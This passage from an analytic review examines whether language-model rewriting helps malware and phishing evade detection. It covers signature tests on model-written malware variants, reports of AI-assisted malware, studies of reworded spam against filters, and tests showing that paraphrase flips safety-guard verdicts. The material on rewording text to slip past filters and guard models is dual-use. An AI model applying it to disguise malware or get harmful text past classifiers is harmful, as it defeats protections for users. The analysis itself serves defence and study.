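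The researchers compared the structure of the programs by tree edit distance. The syntax of a program forms a tree. The expression (a + b) × 2, for example, has five nodes. The multiplication is at the top, the addition and the 2 are below it, and a and b are below the addition. The distance between two trees is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and relabelings that turns one into the other. Replacing the plus with a minus changes one of the five nodes, so the distance divided by the number of nodes is 0.2. The researchers compared meaning by the distance between embeddings, as in the studies of diversity collapse, but used a model trained on code. The table gives the average over all pairs of versions.

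| Part of the program | Structure, plain request | Structure, variety requested | Meaning, plain request | Meaning, variety requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding files | 0.347 | 0.376 | 0.065 | 0.076 |
| Encryption | 0.379 | 0.432 | 0.120 | 0.108 |
| Sending | 0.241 | 0.257 | 0.171 | 0.099 |
| Joining the parts | 0.085 | 0.384 | 0.025 | 0.144 |

Even with a plain request, the first three parts had average structural distances of 0.24 to 0.38. Asking for variety added little to these averages, but it eliminated near-duplicates, so that even the two most similar encryption parts were 0.26 apart. It changed the fourth part much more, which the model had written in almost the same way every time when given the plain request.

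The distances in meaning stayed small, and for encryption and sending they fell when the researchers asked for variety. For encryption, Claude then used a different cipher design in every version, drawn from five broad families, yet the average semantic distance fell slightly. All the versions did the same job and took the same kind of input, and this evidently affected the embeddings more than the mathematics of the ciphers did. The small distances therefore reflect what the code is for much more than how it works, and a cryptographer would not call the designs equivalent.

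Hortea and colleagues also tried seven small open models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, on the file-finding part alone. The largest produced 126 working versions in 2,480 attempts, and the others almost none. Those 126 versions had average distances of 0.45 in structure and 0.42 in meaning, both higher than Claude's. The researchers attributed this to broken code, such as stray prose in the middle of a file, rather than real variety. Mistakes can inflate a diversity score, as they do for base models, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with these versions having passed the tests. The experiment also doesn't show how much the output of larger open models would vary.

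### Clustering the versions

Security firms receive far more files than their analysts can read, so they use software to group similar files and then examine a few from each group. Hortea and colleagues tested a common clustering method called DBSCAN, which forms a group wherever enough files lie within a chosen radius of one another and labels the rest as noise. When they had asked for variety and compared the versions by structure, DBSCAN labelled between 88 and 93 per cent of the versions as noise for three of the four parts, so an analyst relying on its groups would have learned almost nothing about which files belonged together.

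The request for variety only partly explains the noise. For the file-finding part, 91 per cent of the versions were already noise after a plain request. For the sending part, the share fell from 81 to 2 per cent, because the varied versions formed two clear families. Only the joining part changed as expected, from no noise to 90 per cent. These comparisons are loose, because the researchers chose the radius separately for each set to get the best-separated groups, and a wider radius leaves fewer files as noise. The radius ranged from 0.05 to 0.35, and for the sending part it was seven times as wide in the second set as in the first.

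Clustering by meaning, by contrast, put all the varied versions into a single group in three of the four parts. Hortea and colleagues count this as a weakness, since the software could not tell the versions apart. It could equally be a strength for a scanner, which only has to recognise that they are all the same malware. That depends on whether harmless programs would fall outside the group, which cannot be determined from distances among the 200 versions.

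### One rule or two

The simplest method did best. The researchers split each part into tokens (names, numbers and symbols), collected every run of one to ten tokens, and counted how many of the 100 versions in a set contained each run. A run that occurs in all 100 can serve as a signature for the whole set. When there was no such run, they chose the run found in the most versions, then the run found in the most remaining versions, and so on until every version was covered. For example, suppose phrase A occurs in notices 1 to 3, phrase B in notices 3 and 4, and phrase C in notices 4 and 5. The procedure chooses A and then C, and these two signatures cover all five notices.

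One rule caught every version of the sending and joining parts at every length of token run, whether or not the researchers had asked for variety. With runs of ten tokens, the file-finding and encryption parts each needed two rules when the researchers had asked for variety, and the encryption part needed three when they had not.

Hortea and colleagues write in their abstract that a single signature detects every version, but in their discussion that some parts may need up to two rules. The figures differ because the abstract is about complete programs, while the discussion is about each part separately, as if a scanner had only the encryption code to examine. A complete program contains all four parts, so one rule for the sending or the joining part is enough to flag it. The figure of two also covers only the versions written for variety, so it omits the one case that needed three.

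A single rule could catch so much because the parts had to connect to each other in an agreed form, which the model kept in every version while it rewrote the rest. Average distance counts every difference between versions, so it is a poor guide to how well a signature will work. The encryption parts were 0.43 apart on average, but two rules still covered them because a signature only has to match something the versions share. The virus BadBoy was easy to detect for the same reason, even though its subroutines were shuffled.

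The perfect score has several limitations. The researchers selected their rules with all 100 versions available. This proved that a suitable rule existed, but an analyst who has just received the first version must guess which features will recur. Hortea and colleagues believe that one sample would be enough but did not test this, though the features do seem easy to spot. To avoid false positives, they sensibly excluded runs made up entirely of Lua's built-in vocabulary, but they did not measure how many harmless programs a rule would flag. They also conclude that fuzzy hashes remain effective. The token runs cannot show this, because a fuzzy hash compares whole files, and these files differed a good deal overall. Finally, the result covers one kind of program, written in one language by one model, and the score may not hold for other kinds.

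### Malware in real attacks

PROMPTFLUX, the first malware designed to have a language model rewrite it, did not work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) listed it among five malware families with new AI features. Google's analysts had seen three of the five in real operations, but not PROMPTFLUX. It had a function to replace its code with a new version from Google's model Gemini, but its developer had left the function switched off. The analysts judged that PROMPTFLUX was in development or testing and could not compromise a victim's device.

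By contrast, APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used PROMPTSTEAL in live operations against Ukraine. The malware queried a model for commands to collect information from a computer. The model therefore supplied part of the program's function, whereas in PROMPTFLUX it was meant to disguise the program. Both count as malware that calls a model, so a tally of "AI malware" is weak evidence of how much of it changes its form.

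The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described HONESTCUE, malware that obtained the code for its second stage from Gemini instead of carrying it. All the samples came from one VirusTotal submitter and showed small incremental changes, which suggested to the analysts that a single person or small group was testing a proof of concept. The analysts had not seen government hackers achieve any breakthrough that changed the overall threat.

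The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) names four malware families in which a model helped with obfuscation (making code hard to recognise or understand). Two are PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE. The May text describes HONESTCUE as modifying itself, in words Google had earlier used for PROMPTFLUX, but the more detailed February account does not support this. The other two, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, did appear in real intrusions that targeted Ukrainian organisations and that Google links to Russia. Both contain large amounts of working but irrelevant code that a model wrote to hide the harmful part.

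This kind of padding is a weaker disguise than the one Carlini and colleagues had in mind. It makes a program look innocent, but the padding may be the same for every victim, in which case a signature works as well as before. Google's analysts called the use of models for obfuscation "often experimental", but they also saw a move towards evasive software, and the two malware families used against Ukraine had clearly gone beyond experiments.

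By November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) focused mainly on agents, AI systems that carry out long series of actions without supervision. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one agent could turn newly released software patches into attacks on machines that did not have them yet. Google found that the agents currently give up stealth for speed. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) quotes John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat group, as saying that attackers mostly go after known, unfixed weaknesses, only much faster and on a larger scale.

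Fast attacks are hard to stop with signatures even when the code does not vary. Somebody has to find the first copy, write a rule and distribute it, and the rule cannot protect machines attacked before it reaches them. Google's analysts expect the agents to become stealthier as the underlying models improve, so the present trade-off may not last.

### Twelve files out of 405

Google's reports describe individual malware families but not how common they are. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attempts a count. Unit 42 collected 405 malware files with some connection to AI and searched for them in the records of computers that run the company's protection software. It found only 12 (3 per cent), and the software had raised an alert for each. Network records contained some 15 to 20 of the files.

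Most of the remaining files were demonstrations by researchers or samples that companies used to test their own defences. Some were set up to demand ransom payments to an address from which nobody could collect the money. Others contained no AI and only used a name such as ChatGPT to attract victims. Anyone who judged the threat by the number of samples in public collections would therefore greatly overestimate it.

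The 12 files belong to five families. Unit 42 reports seven variants of FunkSec, a ransomware program probably written with a model's help, but it lists eight, and the total is 12 only with eight. The variants shared a codebase, and the developer compiled them within six days in January 2025, a pace that Unit 42 considers a sign that a model helped. A list of exact hashes would have needed a new entry for each variant. The products blocked all the variants, but they also had other methods available, including some that watch what a program does when it runs.

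Of the four remaining files, one was a fake recipe application and another impersonated a component of a Chinese antivirus product. Unit 42 included the second because it arrived alongside AI-themed bait. Neither is evidence about model-written code. The number of files also differs from the number of attacks, since the recipe application alone reached more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts.

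For the question of polymorphism, Unit 42's search method matters more than its result, because the method is least able to detect the self-rewriting malware that Carlini and colleagues had predicted. Unit 42 searched for 405 SHA-256 hashes, and a hash finds only exact copies. If a program had rewritten itself for every victim, the copies on the victims' machines would have had hashes that were not on the list, and Unit 42 would have recorded the family as absent.

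The records are also older than the title suggests. Those from protected computers run from December 2024 to June 2025, when Google identified PROMPTFLUX. They end before HONESTCUE appeared and do not cover 2026.

Detecting 12 files out of 12 also does not establish that the software misses nothing. Even with a random sample, a product that catches only 78 per cent of such malware would catch all 12 about one time in twenty. These files were not a random sample, since eight came from one family and somebody had already recognised all 405 as malicious or suspicious. A detection rate is the number of attacks detected divided by the number detected plus the number missed, and a security firm's records include only the attacks it detected. The same 12 detections could mean a rate of 100 per cent if the firm missed nothing, or 50 per cent if it missed another 12.

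Palo Alto Networks benefits if customers believe its existing products stop AI malware, and Unit 42's report recommends several of them by name. Google sells security services too. It also provides Gemini, the model that PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE called, so its analysts have an unusually good view of the misuse of that model and a poorer view of the misuse of others. None of this makes the findings wrong, but neither company's reports include a figure for how often model-written malware gets past a scanner in practice.

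### Traces of generated code

Google's analysts could often tell that a model had written a piece of malware because it contained things that a criminal would have little reason to add. CANFAIL had comments explaining that certain blocks of code were not used. LONGSTREAM made the same harmless system query 32 times. A script that exploited a previously unknown weakness had tutorial-style explanations, the tidy layout of a textbook example and a made-up severity score that looked official. The analysts concluded with high confidence that an AI model had helped to develop the script, although they did not think the model was Gemini.

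Such traces show who or what wrote the code, but not whether it is harmful. Honest programmers use the same models and get the same helpful comments, so a filter that flagged every file with textbook formatting would produce many false positives. The traces are more useful to an analyst who already has reason to suspect a file.

Sometimes a trace is specific enough to serve as a signature. COINBAIT, a kit for building fake cryptocurrency websites, contained wordy, consistently formatted log messages that recorded each step of the theft. Google took them as a sign that a model had written the code, and called them a unique fingerprint for the malware family. The messages were an invariant, like the agreed forms in the programs of Hortea and colleagues, although COINBAIT did not need them to work.

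Agents leave traces in their actions as well as in their code. According to Markovic, Google found that the attack frameworks produced patterns in network traffic and code that made them easier to catch. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, also from Unit 42, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked intrusions in which agents used standard tools and left distinct traces of their operation.

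In all these examples, somebody noticed a trace that the model had left. Without one, model-written malware would look like a person's work, and analysts would have filed it under ordinary malware. The published cases therefore cannot show what share of generated code is recognisable. For the same reason, the number of programs with model-written disguises could be considerably higher than the few families Google has named.

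## Spam filters and reworded messages

A model can reword an email more freely than it can rewrite malware, because an email only has to persuade its reader, while some parts of malware must keep working together for it to run. This could help people who send spam, meaning unwanted bulk mail, or phishing, which tricks recipients into revealing passwords, paying money or opening harmful files. How much it helps depends on the filter. Some filters check whether many other people have received the same text, and others add up the evidence from individual words.

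### Fingerprints of bulk mail

Mail servers can pool their records to find out whether a message was sent in bulk, which someone who receives a single copy cannot tell. Each server computes a fingerprint of every message, usually a hash of the text, and sends it to a shared database that counts how often each fingerprint has arrived. When the count passes a limit, all participating servers can treat further copies as bulk mail.

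A high count shows that a message is bulk mail, but not that it is unwanted. A bank's notice of new terms may go to more people than a scam does, so administrators have to keep lists of senders whose bulk mail is welcome. Spammers also learned to defeat exact hashes by adding a name or a few random characters to each copy. Developers responded with filters that use fuzzy hashes or ignore the parts that tend to vary.

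Complete rewording is a bigger problem, because every version gets its own count. If the limit is 100 copies, a spammer with one text can deliver about 100 before the servers block it. With a thousand texts, the total could reach 100,000. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* describes a similar problem with attachments, which often have unique hashes even when they do the same thing, so blocklists fill up with entries that rarely match anything again. It also reports that 18 per cent of the malicious emails identified in 2025 were conversational attacks, which ask the recipient to reply or carry out a routine task and need no link or attachment that a filter could check.

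### The naive Bayes score

A naive Bayes filter can judge a message that nobody has received before. It learns from mail that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail, by counting how often each word occurs in the two groups. Bayes's theorem then gives the probability that a message containing the word w is spam:

P(spam | w) = P(w | spam) × P(spam) / P(w)

To combine several words, the filter multiplies their ratios:

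P(spam | w_1, ..., w_n) / P(legitimate | w_1, ..., w_n) = (P(spam) / P(legitimate)) × Π_i (P(w_i | spam) / P(w_i | legitimate))

The left side is the odds that the message is spam, and odds of r correspond to a probability of r / (1 + r). The method is "naive" because it treats the words as independent within each group, although in reality "free" makes "lunch" more likely. The method also ignores word order.

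Suppose half of all mail is spam, and a colleague sends the message "free lunch Friday". The table gives invented frequencies for these words and one alternative.

| Word | Share of spam with the word | Share of legitimate mail with the word | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | 20% | 4% | 5 |
| lunch | 1% | 4% | 0.25 |
| Friday | 2% | 5% | 0.4 |
| today | 10% | 5% | 2 |

The word "free" occurs in 12 per cent of all mail, so on its own it gives a spam probability of 0.20 × 0.5 / 0.12, or 0.83, which is odds of 5. The other two words lower the odds to 5 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.5, a probability of 0.33. If the colleague waits until Friday morning and writes "free lunch today" instead, the odds become 2.5 and the probability 0.71. A filter that blocks everything above 0.5 would deliver the first invitation and block the second, although both offer the same lunch.

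The formula does not include the sender's intention. A fraudster who used "free lunch Friday" as bait would get the same 0.33 as the colleague. The method worked well for years because spammers used distinctive words, which made vocabulary a good substitute for intent. A filter can also learn new vocabulary once users have reported enough examples. Until then, as *PiMRef* (2025) points out, a detector trained on past phishing may miss new attacks and flag harmless mail.

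In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) applied the single-word formula to a sample of 200 emails to test the effect of rewording. The older phishing messages scored high because of a few conspicuous terms. The versions reworded by a language model used more neutral vocabulary and scored much closer to legitimate mail.

### Tests on old spam

In 2024, two groups of researchers measured how much rewording lowers detection. Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, tested SpamAssassin, an open-source filter that combines Bayesian scoring with other checks. They started with 2,399 spam messages from a public collection almost twenty years old, kept those the filter recognised as spam, and had the model GPT-3.5 Turbo reword the text. In one version of the test, each message kept its original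 headers, the lines that record details such as its sender and route. In the other, they removed all but the basic headers, so that the verdict depended mainly on the text.

SpamAssassin missed 107 of 1,135 reworded messages (9.4 per cent) with their original headers, and 101 of 137 (73.7 per cent) with minimal headers. After rewording, the filter therefore missed most of the messages it could recognise by their text alone. With the original headers, the more realistic condition, it could usually still detect reworded spam from the headers.

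Josten and Weis also report that the filter passed 95.8 per cent of the original spam by the end of the procedure. Rewording accounts for little of this. With the headers removed, the filter passed 1,902 of the 2,091 messages (91 per cent) before any rewording, and rewording added only 101 more.

The design also exaggerates the effect. Because the researchers reworded only messages that the filter had caught, the detection rate started at 100 per cent and could only fall. Some of these messages were probably so close to the limit that almost any change would have pushed them below it. Rewording might also have made the filter catch some messages it had missed, but the researchers did not test those. They ran SpamAssassin in its default configuration and do not mention training it, so the result may reflect its fixed rules more than naive Bayes.

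Afane and colleagues used two collections of email, of 1,200 and 800 messages, each half phishing and half legitimate. They tested three widely used spam filters, three statistical classifiers (including naive Bayes), and five language models asked to act as detectors. Detection fell for all eleven, including those that do more than count words, when a language model had reworded the phishing messages. When one of the language models explained its verdicts, it relied heavily on particular words and patterns, much as a simpler filter would.

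These results are now mainly of historical interest because the scams were old and developers have since replaced the models on both sides. Even then, the models' willingness to help was changing. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 20 to 25 per cent of the requests from Josten and Weis, while the newer GPT-4o refused nearly 95 per cent of the same requests. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) similarly reports that only 88 of about 300 phishing emails generated for a test were convincing enough to use, partly because of the models' safeguards. Refusals make such studies smaller, and picking out the convincing messages by hand makes them less representative.

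### Tests of newer detectors

*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) introduces a larger data set called PhishFuzzer. It contains 3,300 real emails, grouped into phishing, spam and valid mail, and 19,800 variants. A language model wrote six variants of each email, including the valid ones, and kept the original's purpose. The researchers then asked two newer language models, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro, to classify all 23,100 messages.

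Qwen was less accurate on the variants than on the originals, but Gemini was equally accurate or up to two percentage points more accurate. Rewording therefore does not defeat every detector. Gemini may have improved partly because the variants no longer contained the old emails' encoding errors and leftover formatting.

A model's average accuracy can stay the same while its verdicts on individual messages change. Toth and colleagues grouped each original message with its six variants and counted how often a model classified all seven correctly. Given only the subject and text, Gemini got all seven right in 61 per cent of the groups, all seven wrong in 14 per cent, and some right and some wrong in the remaining quarter. Qwen had mixed results in nearly a third of the groups. When the models also saw the sender, links and attachment names, the share of groups with mixed results fell to 22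 per cent for Gemini and 27 per cent for Qwen.

Both models were much better at finding phishing than at finding spam. Working from the text alone, Gemini passed 33 phishing messages as valid, compared with 1,190 for Qwen, but it also flagged 398 valid messages as phishing, compared with 29 for Qwen. Some of Gemini's advantage therefore came from being stricter. Gemini recognised 29 per cent of the spam and Qwen 25 per cent, and they mistook most of the rest for valid mail. A better understanding of language would not fully solve this problem, because the same weekly offers from a shop are welcome to a customer who signed up for them and spam to someone who did not.

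The labels in old collections are not fully reliable either. With the extra data, Gemini classified only one supposed phishing message as valid in all seven versions. The researchers found that this message was a genuine inquiry from a scientist at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. It came from one of the two collections that Afane and colleagues had used.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared ten existing detectors, five from universities and five from industry. They scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which counts errors on both phishing and legitimate mail. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one no better than chance. Nine of the ten scored lower on phishing written by models than on phishing written by people. The best detector's score fell from 0.78 to 0.53, while one of the weaker ones rose from 0.22 to 0.27. The two sets of messages came from different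 sources, so Chen and colleagues caution that the general decline may have causes other than who wrote the text.

A second comparison removed this uncertainty by using three reworded versions of the same 1,600 phishing messages. The detectors' results differed significantly between the versions, and only the rewording could explain the difference. The choice of model also mattered. On phishing from one model, a detector called SecureNet caught 7.4 per cent and another, based on the learning method XGBoost, caught 87.8 per cent. Yet both had an MCC of about 0.20, because MCC also counts mistakes with legitimate mail. A detection rate therefore means little without the number of false positives, and a rate measured on one model's writing may not hold for another's.

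Changes in legitimate mail can also deprive a filter of a useful clue, even if criminals do nothing to hide it. In messages written by people, Chen and colleagues found that certain combinations of persuasive techniques, such as appeals to authority, were more common in phishing than in harmless mail. This difference mostly disappeared in model-written messages, largely because the harmless messages had become more persuasive as well.

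### Spam before and after ChatGPT

In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) estimated how often criminals use language models, which laboratory tests cannot show. They used hundreds of thousands of real messages that the security company Barracuda Networks had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. Their main difficulty was that nobody knew who or what had written each message.

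The researchers used OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a cutoff, because people had almost certainly written nearly all malicious email before then. If a detector of model-written text flags a message from early 2022, it has probably made a mistake, so the share of older mail it flags estimates its false-positive rate. The researchers calibrated three detection methods on this older mail and on a varied set of messages they had generated themselves.

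A little algebra shows why both sets are useful. Suppose a detector flags a share f of recent mail, a share a of mail written by people, and a share t of mail written by models. If p is the true share of recent mail that models wrote, then f = t × p + a × (1 − p), and therefore

p = (f − a) / (t − a)

The old mail provides a, the share of human-written messages that the detector wrongly flags, and the generated messages provide an estimate of t, the share of model-written messages that it correctly flags. In an invented example where a is 1 per cent, t is 80 per cent and the detector flags 40 per cent of recent mail, p, the share of recent mail written by a model, is about 49 per cent. In practice, t is uncertain, because criminals may use different models or instructions from those the researchers used. Assuming that the detector finds every model-written message, so that t is 1, gives the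 lowest possible value of p, which is 39 per cent in this example.

All three methods showed a steady rise in model-written email after the release of ChatGPT. Using the most precise one, Hao and colleagues conservatively estimated that models had written at least 51 per cent of the spam in the collection by April 2025. The figure was at least 14 per cent for business email compromise, a kind of fraud in which the attacker typically writes to a senior employee to request a payment.

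The calibration assumes that human writing has stayed much the same since 2022. If spammers have since started using grammar checkers or picked up phrases from chatbots, a detector may now mistake more of the messages they wrote themselves for a model's. The agreement between the three methods does not rule this out, because all three relied on the same older mail.

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that messages attributed to models were more formal and sophisticated than the other messages and had fewer grammatical mistakes, but were no more or less urgent. The attackers therefore seemed to be polishing their usual messages rather than inventing new kinds of fraud. Some of the spam also appeared to be different versions of the same message.

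### What the spammers were trying to do

Barracuda suggests that attackers test these versions against each other, as marketers do with advertisements, partly to find wordings that get past filters. The evidence for this aim is indirect, because a set of variants would look the same whether the sender was comparing results, trying to avoid a fingerprint count, or asking a chatbot for a new text each time.

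Wei Hao, the lead author, has described attackers' motive for using AI in two ways. In TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, he says that they mainly use it to evade spam filters and reduce mistakes. In *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025), he says that they mainly use it to improve the quality of their emails, and mentions harder detection as a result. The data fit both statements. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) has since provided evidence of intent to evade filters, reporting on a criminal product sold to get past them.

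A more serious limitation, which also affected Unit 42's count of malware, is that the collection contains only mail that Barracuda caught. If its filters stop 99 per cent of all spam, whoever wrote it, then models also wrote 51 per cent of the spam sent to its customers. But if the filters stop 99 per cent of the spam that people write and only half of what models write, then models wrote about 67 per cent of the spam sent, and a third of all spam reaches the inbox. The caught mail would look the same in both cases, so the 51 per cent figure cannot show whether models help spam get through. If they do, it underestimates the share of spam that models write.

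Barracuda sells protection against such mail and lists Asaf Cidon, one of the study's senior authors, as an adviser and former senior vice president. This is a reason to examine the method closely, but the method is sound for what it measures. Cidon also told TechRepublic that nobody needed to worry yet about text-only spam.

Researchers do not yet know how much more spam people receive because spammers use language models. Among the laboratory tests, Chen and colleagues show that rewording alone can change a detector's verdict, but their messages came from public data sets, and the detectors lacked some of the evidence that a mail service has, such as a sender's history. In the field study, Hao and colleagues show that spammers had adopted language models on a large scale by 2025, which makes the laboratory results more important, but they do not show that more of the spammers' mail arrived.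 Multiplying the share of spam written by models by the share that a filter missed in a test would not give a valid estimate, because the 73.7 per cent that SpamAssassin missed applies to 137 old messages without their headers, not to modern spam in a modern mail system. To measure the effect, researchers would need a random sample of delivered mail that people had checked for spam, ideally from before and after spammers began to use models.

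### Polished writing as a clue

Model-written mail has a recognisable style that a filter could use to detect it. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, measures features such as sentence length and punctuation instead of looking for suspicious words. Post-training makes a model's answers more alike, so even if a spammer gets a thousand different texts from one model, they may still be similar in style.

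The published results are encouraging, but the samples are small. *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* used 63 phishing messages, all from GPT-4o. According to *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026), one earlier detector achieved an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) of 91 per cent on 333 generated messages, although its developers had trained it only on older phishing and harmless mail. Another identified 98.96 per cent of generated phishing. This second detector appears to be the one that did far worse in the comparison by Chen and colleagues, where its MCC ranged from −0.15 to 0.41 depending on which model had written the messages. It had probably learned to recognise the writing of particular models rather than model-written phishing in general.

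Language models can also serve as detectors without special training. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 97.25 per cent accurate on 381 emails, with no false positives. The result is good, but the sample is too small to show that false positives are rare enough for everyday use. Even if all 381 emails had been legitimate, a detector that wrongly flags one legitimate message in 130 would have had about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of them.

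False positives are the main objection to judging mail by its style. Teesside University reports that when the researchers who studied the 63 messages sent legitimate AI-written emails to three mail services, one service marked 58 to 66 per cent of them as spam. Many people have good reasons to let a model polish their messages, especially when writing in a foreign language.

A model's writing style could quickly lose its value as a clue to spam as models write more legitimate mail. Suppose a perfect test for model-written text would flag 51 per cent of spam, the share found by Hao and colleagues. If models write 10 per cent of legitimate mail, the naive Bayes ratio is 5.1, which makes the style about as suspicious as the word "free" in the lunch invitation. If they write 40 per cent, the ratio drops to 1.3. For business email compromise, where the share is 14 per cent, the same increase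 would lower the ratio from 1.4 to 0.35, so the style would then count as evidence that a message was genuine.

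## Safety classifiers and reworded text

A chat service gains little from counting copies, because most conversations happen only once. Many developers therefore add a separate guard model that scores prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), guard models inspect requests before the chatbot answers and help decide whether to allow, block, log or escalate them. Some also check the answer. Like a naive Bayes filter, a guard model can score a sentence that nobody has written before, but it also considers word order and context. It should classify two sentences with the same meaning the same way, but it often doesn't.

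### From a text to a verdict

Most guards are language models that developers have fine-tuned to classify text. *Defensive M2S* (2026) credits Llama Guard with starting this approach. Meta released Llama Guard in 2023 with six categories of harm. Later guards added other tasks. WildGuard, for example, detects whether a chatbot has refused a request.

To get a verdict, a program puts the text into a template with instructions, and often a list of forbidden subjects, and the guard computes a score for every token that could come next, just as a chatbot does. The program then looks only at the scores of the two possible verdicts, z_safe and z_unsafe. The softmax function turns them into a safety score between 0 and 1:

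p = exp(z_safe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_safe − z_unsafe)))

The safety score, p, depends only on the difference between the two scores. A difference of 0 gives a p of 0.5, 2 gives 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12. The program compares p with a threshold, often 0.5, and treats anything below it as unsafe. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would catch more harmful text but also block more harmless text.

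Chance seems to have little effect on a guard's verdict, even when the guard writes out its reasoning first. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that sampling a guard's reasoning five times changed only 2.5 per cent of its verdicts on text. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of moderation systems, ran most of them five times on the same 1,400 prompts, and the detection rates of three well-known ones varied by about 0.1 percentage points. If a guard changes its verdict on a reworded text, the new wording is therefore a more likely cause than chance.

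### What a guard learns from its examples

A signature records something about one harmful item, whereas a guard is trained on thousands of labelled texts until its verdicts fit the labels. It can therefore recognise harmful text that doesn't match any example word for word. But training does not separate what makes a text harmful from what merely accompanies harm. If most of the examples containing "kill" are threats, the word alone may lower a text's safety score.

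*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants to kill a computer process. The XSTest test set collects harmless prompts like this one, and the paper's guard wrongly flagged 4.8 per cent of them. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports similar mistakes with figurative uses of "charge" and "punish". Some of the guard's other apparent mistakes were prompts that did ask about violence or theft, so their "harmless" labels were more doubtful than the guard's decision to flag them.

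*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that in several conventional guards, the unsafe score often jumped as soon as a suspicious fragment appeared in a text. The score from the paper's own guard, which estimates how well the whole text fits harmful and harmless writing, changed more gradually. A jump shows how much a verdict may depend on a few words, but it is not necessarily an error, since a single phrase can change what a text is about.

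*HaloGuard 1.0* warns that moderation data sets often reflect the phrasing and labelling policy of their sources. If a classifier's training examples in a language are mainly attempts to get around a filter, it may treat ordinary questions in that language as suspicious, so developers need both harmless and harmful examples in each language.

Good results on familiar tests may not carry over to new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 that the researchers wrote. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B, the best guard overall, fell from 91 per cent on the public prompts to 34 per cent on the new ones. It may have seen some of the public prompts in training, or the new ones may have been harder. Its accuracy varied by only one percentage point across seven prompt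 templates, which the researchers took as a sign that it had learned general concepts of safety, but the drop on new prompts makes that hard to believe.

### Six guards and their paraphrases

To isolate the effect of wording, Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, reworded chatbot responses while trying to preserve their meaning. In their first example, both responses are refusals, but one guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. The difference z_safe − z_unsafe fell from 3.9 to −0.4, and the verdict changed from safe to unsafe, a change they call a label flip. The word "unsafe" may have caused the drop, as "kill" might in a question about computers.

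The researchers tested six open guards, a larger and a smaller version each of Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. The prompts came from ToxiGen, a data set for research on hate speech. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answered them, reworded each answer several times, and discarded any rewording that it judged to have changed the meaning. The researchers counted a set (an answer and its rewordings) as flipped if the safety score of at least one rewording fell on the other side of 0.5 from the original answer's score. They also sorted the sets by the original answer's score, as confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous (between 0.25 and 0.75) or confidently safe (0.75 or more). The table shows the percentage of sets that flipped.

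| Guard | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 |

Flips in the ambiguous band are unsurprising, because a small change in score can cross the threshold. Outside that band, between 36 and 75 per cent of the confidently unsafe sets flipped, compared with less than 1 per cent of the confidently safe ones.

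The unsafe band is probably very small. Pinneri and Louizos do not state how many sets it contains, but the simplest fractions that match their percentages include 5 out of 14, 7 out of 18 and 17 out of 32. Larger groups could produce the same percentages, but these fractions suggest dozens of sets rather than hundreds. If 5 of 14 sets flipped, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 61 per cent, so the ranking of the guards in this band means little. The safe band must be far larger, because one flip in fewer than about 1,500 sets would round to more than 0.06 per cent. Chance cannot explain the gap between the two bands, but how the researchers selected the sets may explain part of it. When nearly all responses score as safe, some of the few very low scores will be due only to an unlucky choice of words, and rewording will tend to raise them. The SpamAssassin test by Josten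 and Weis had a similar bias, because it reworded only messages that the filter had caught.

A flip can also correct a mistake. Llama Guard 8B scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.21 and its paraphrase "Prevent any unauthorized access" at 0.90. Both sound harmless out of context, though the first may have answered a hostile prompt. They also differ in meaning, because the second would let authorised people in. The flip rate measures how consistent a guard is, not whether it is right, and nobody had labelled these responses by hand.

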